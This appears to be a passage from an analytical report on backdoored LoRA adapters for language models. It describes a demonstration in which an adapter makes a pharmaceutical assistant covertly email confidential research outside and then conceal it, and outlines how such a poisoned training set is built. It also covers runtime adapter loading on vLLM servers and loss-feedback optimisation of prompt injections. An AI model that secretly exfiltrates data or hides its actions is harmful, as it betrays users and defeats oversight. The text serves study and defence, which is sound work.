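Red Hat reproduced Kaplan's demonstration in September 2026. The adapter was for a pharmaceutical company's assistant, built on a model with half a billion weights. When a user mentioned confidential drug research, the model emailed the details to an outside address, then answered normally without mentioning the email. The adapter file was 35 megabytes, and training it took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card.

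The training set had 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned. Some of the other 140 showed the assistant sending legitimate emails to colleagues, so that it would keep using email normally. The adapter thus learned to respond to confidential research rather than just to the presence of an email tool. Souly and colleagues used refusals to create the same kind of contrast.

Across the four prompts in Red Hat's summary, the adapted model leaked data on both prompts about confidential research and behaved normally on a routine email request and a general question. The base model leaked nothing on any of them. These results show that the attack can work, but four prompts are too few to estimate how often it would work or misfire. Neither harmless prompt contained another kind of confidential material, such as a salary list, so it isn't clear how narrow the trigger was.

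Red Hat describes the threat as "not a theoretical risk", but nobody lost any data in its demonstration. The research and the addresses were made up, and the email tool only wrote to a file on the same computer. Red Hat also sells the products it recommends as protection, which is a reason to be careful with its broader claims, though it doesn't make the demonstration wrong.

One of those claims is about an attacker who doesn't need to persuade anyone to download an adapter. vLLM has a setting that lets clients add and remove adapters while the server is running. It is off by default and, according to a warning in vLLM's source code, meant only for local development. Red Hat writes that the setting isn't unusual in real deployments, but gives no count. An attacker who could reach such a server could add a malicious adapter and remove it afterwards, leaving little trace.

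This attacker differs from the four considered so far because they need access to the victim's server. The attack may also be less powerful than Red Hat suggests. In the demonstration, the base model stayed available under its own name, and only requests that named the new adapter used it. To harm other people, the attacker would also need their requests to go to that adapter. The attacker must also put the adapter file somewhere the server can read it.

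### What would count as a real case

A harmful answer from an AI system is not enough to confirm a backdoor attack. Liu and colleagues mention a 14-year-old who took his own life after becoming attached to a character.ai chatbot, and argue that his death shows such threats are real. The death is a reason to take harm from chatbots seriously, but they don't claim that a backdoor or a shared adapter played a part.

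A model file that carries malicious code doesn't count as a backdoored adapter either, because the attack doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. If people counted these files, they would overestimate how often attackers plant hidden behaviour and might conclude that ordinary file scanning solves the problem.

To confirm a behavioural backdoor in a public adapter, an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it reliably changes the adapter's output, and show that the base model doesn't respond the same way. Even this would not prove that somebody meant harm, because a technically similar mechanism can serve as a fingerprint. Li and colleagues' LoRA-FP method trains a trigger and a fixed response into an adapter so that the owner can later prove where a model came from. To tell a fingerprint from a malicious backdoor, an investigator would need to look at what the response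 does and who benefits from it.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Even if nobody had ever reported such a case, that would be weak evidence that no attacks had taken place. For an attack to be reported, a victim has to notice the behaviour, suspect the adapter, find the trigger and tell the public. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of being reported, the chance that 50 independent attacks would produce no reports would be 0.99^50, or about 61 percent.

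The 1 percent is invented, but there are good reasons to think the true figure is low. An attacker who delivers the trigger personally may use it only a few times, and each success can look like an ordinary mistake. The clean security filter in Lelle missed about 8 percent of malicious messages. On 1,000 malicious messages a month, that is about 83 misses. That number would vary by about 9 from month to month, so five more misses caused by a backdoor would not stand out.

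The messages themselves might expose the attacker, depending on the trigger. Chen and colleagues asked 34 students to pick which of five inputs contained the trigger, judging only by how natural each seemed. For the adapter that masks personal data, whose trigger was an out-of-place sentence, 97 percent chose correctly. For the two topic triggers, the students did worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing, even though they knew that one of the inputs contained a trigger, which real users would not know.

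In Red Hat's demonstration, both the input and the answer would look like normal work. Only a record of the emails the assistant sent would reveal the leak. An organisation that keeps such records has a good chance of catching this kind of backdoor without knowing the trigger. Records of actions wouldn't help against a chatbot that recommends a particular medicine, since its only action is to answer.

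All this makes the absence of reports uninformative, but it isn't evidence that attacks are common. An attacker might find it easier to send a fraudulent email, steal a password or hide instructions in a web page. We can't tell from upload counts and laboratory success rates how many attackers would choose an adapter instead.

### How taxonomies describe the attacker

Official and academic taxonomies are meant to give people common terms for different attacks. NIST's statement that backdoor attacks on predictive models require control of both training and test data doesn't fit the pharmaceutical assistant well, because there the attacker controls the training and the victim types the trigger. (The assistant generates text, so it isn't strictly the kind of model that NIST's statement covers.)

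The assistant doesn't meet NIST's condition that a trigger be rare in normal operation either. Its users work on confidential drug research every day, but the email is hidden from them, so they have little reason to be suspicious. Hiding the action can keep an agent's backdoor from being noticed, as a rare trigger does for a chatbot's.

Zhou and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and access, and by the stage at which the attack happens. They conclude that most backdoors in language models are white-box attacks on a model's integrity, made during training, because the attacker needs access to training or fine-tuning data. But an attacker can add some examples to a dataset with much less than full knowledge of the system. In their own table, they label several data-poisoning attacks gray-box, which seems more accurate.

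Surveys also label the same attack differently. BadEdit plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. Zhou and colleagues list it as gray-box, whereas Li and colleagues describe it as needing white-box access. A plain description of what the attacker needs, such as "can read and change the weights", is more useful than either label.

Li and colleagues come closer to this with four types of access:

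- adding malicious examples to fine-tuning data
- reading and changing a model's weights
- distributing an adapter
- uploading data to a commercial fine-tuning service and observing the results

This scheme names adapters explicitly and states that an attacker who distributes one doesn't need to control the training process. That makes sense if "the training process" means the victim's training, since the publisher of an adapter controls how the adapter is trained.

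The five goals that Li and colleagues list mostly describe how well an attack works, such as whether it is stealthy or persistent. They leave out what the attacker hopes to gain, such as money, stolen data or political influence, which a defender also needs to know. The pharmaceutical assistant and a chatbot that insults a politician might be equally stealthy and persistent, but a company would look for them in different places.

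Some attackers also use fine-tuning access to improve malicious inputs rather than to alter the model. Li and colleagues describe an attack that used Google's fine-tuning service to improve a prompt injection against Google's Gemini models. The service reported the training loss, which the attacker used as feedback to search for better text while leaving the model almost unchanged. Google responded by restricting some of the service's training options, which also made the service less useful to honest customers.

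### Which attackers researchers study

Li and colleagues identify the data-only attacker as the most common assumption in the literature, and the attacks in their own review show the same tendency. Of the 15 attacks they summarise in their chapter on attacks during fine-tuning, 11 rely on poisoned data and 4 use a commercial fine-tuning service. Their section on adapters covers only two attacks, LoRATK and CBA, along with the fingerprinting method.

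This count covers only what one group chose to review, and it omits several of the adapter attacks described in earlier sections. It is also a poor guide to what criminals do, because the number of papers on an attack may reflect how easy the attack is to test. A researcher can study poisoned data by adding examples to a public dataset and running standard training, whereas studying a repackager requires collecting real adapters and working around their missing data.

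The surveys also differ on whether to cover the input-only attacker, which makes that attacker hard to compare with the others. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks that work only through prompts, examples in a prompt or retrieved documents, while Zhou and colleagues include them as attacks on a model already in use. Someone who read only Li and colleagues' survey, the later of the two, could learn many ways to change a model but not whether a well-chosen prompt would have been enough.

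Attacks from older papers may not work on current models either. When Li and colleagues repeated some published attacks under the same conditions, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on modern ones. Backdoors that had transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models didn't transfer at all in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. These failures might partly reflect the choice of models and settings, but they are a good reason to test an attack on a given model before assuming that an attacker could use it there.
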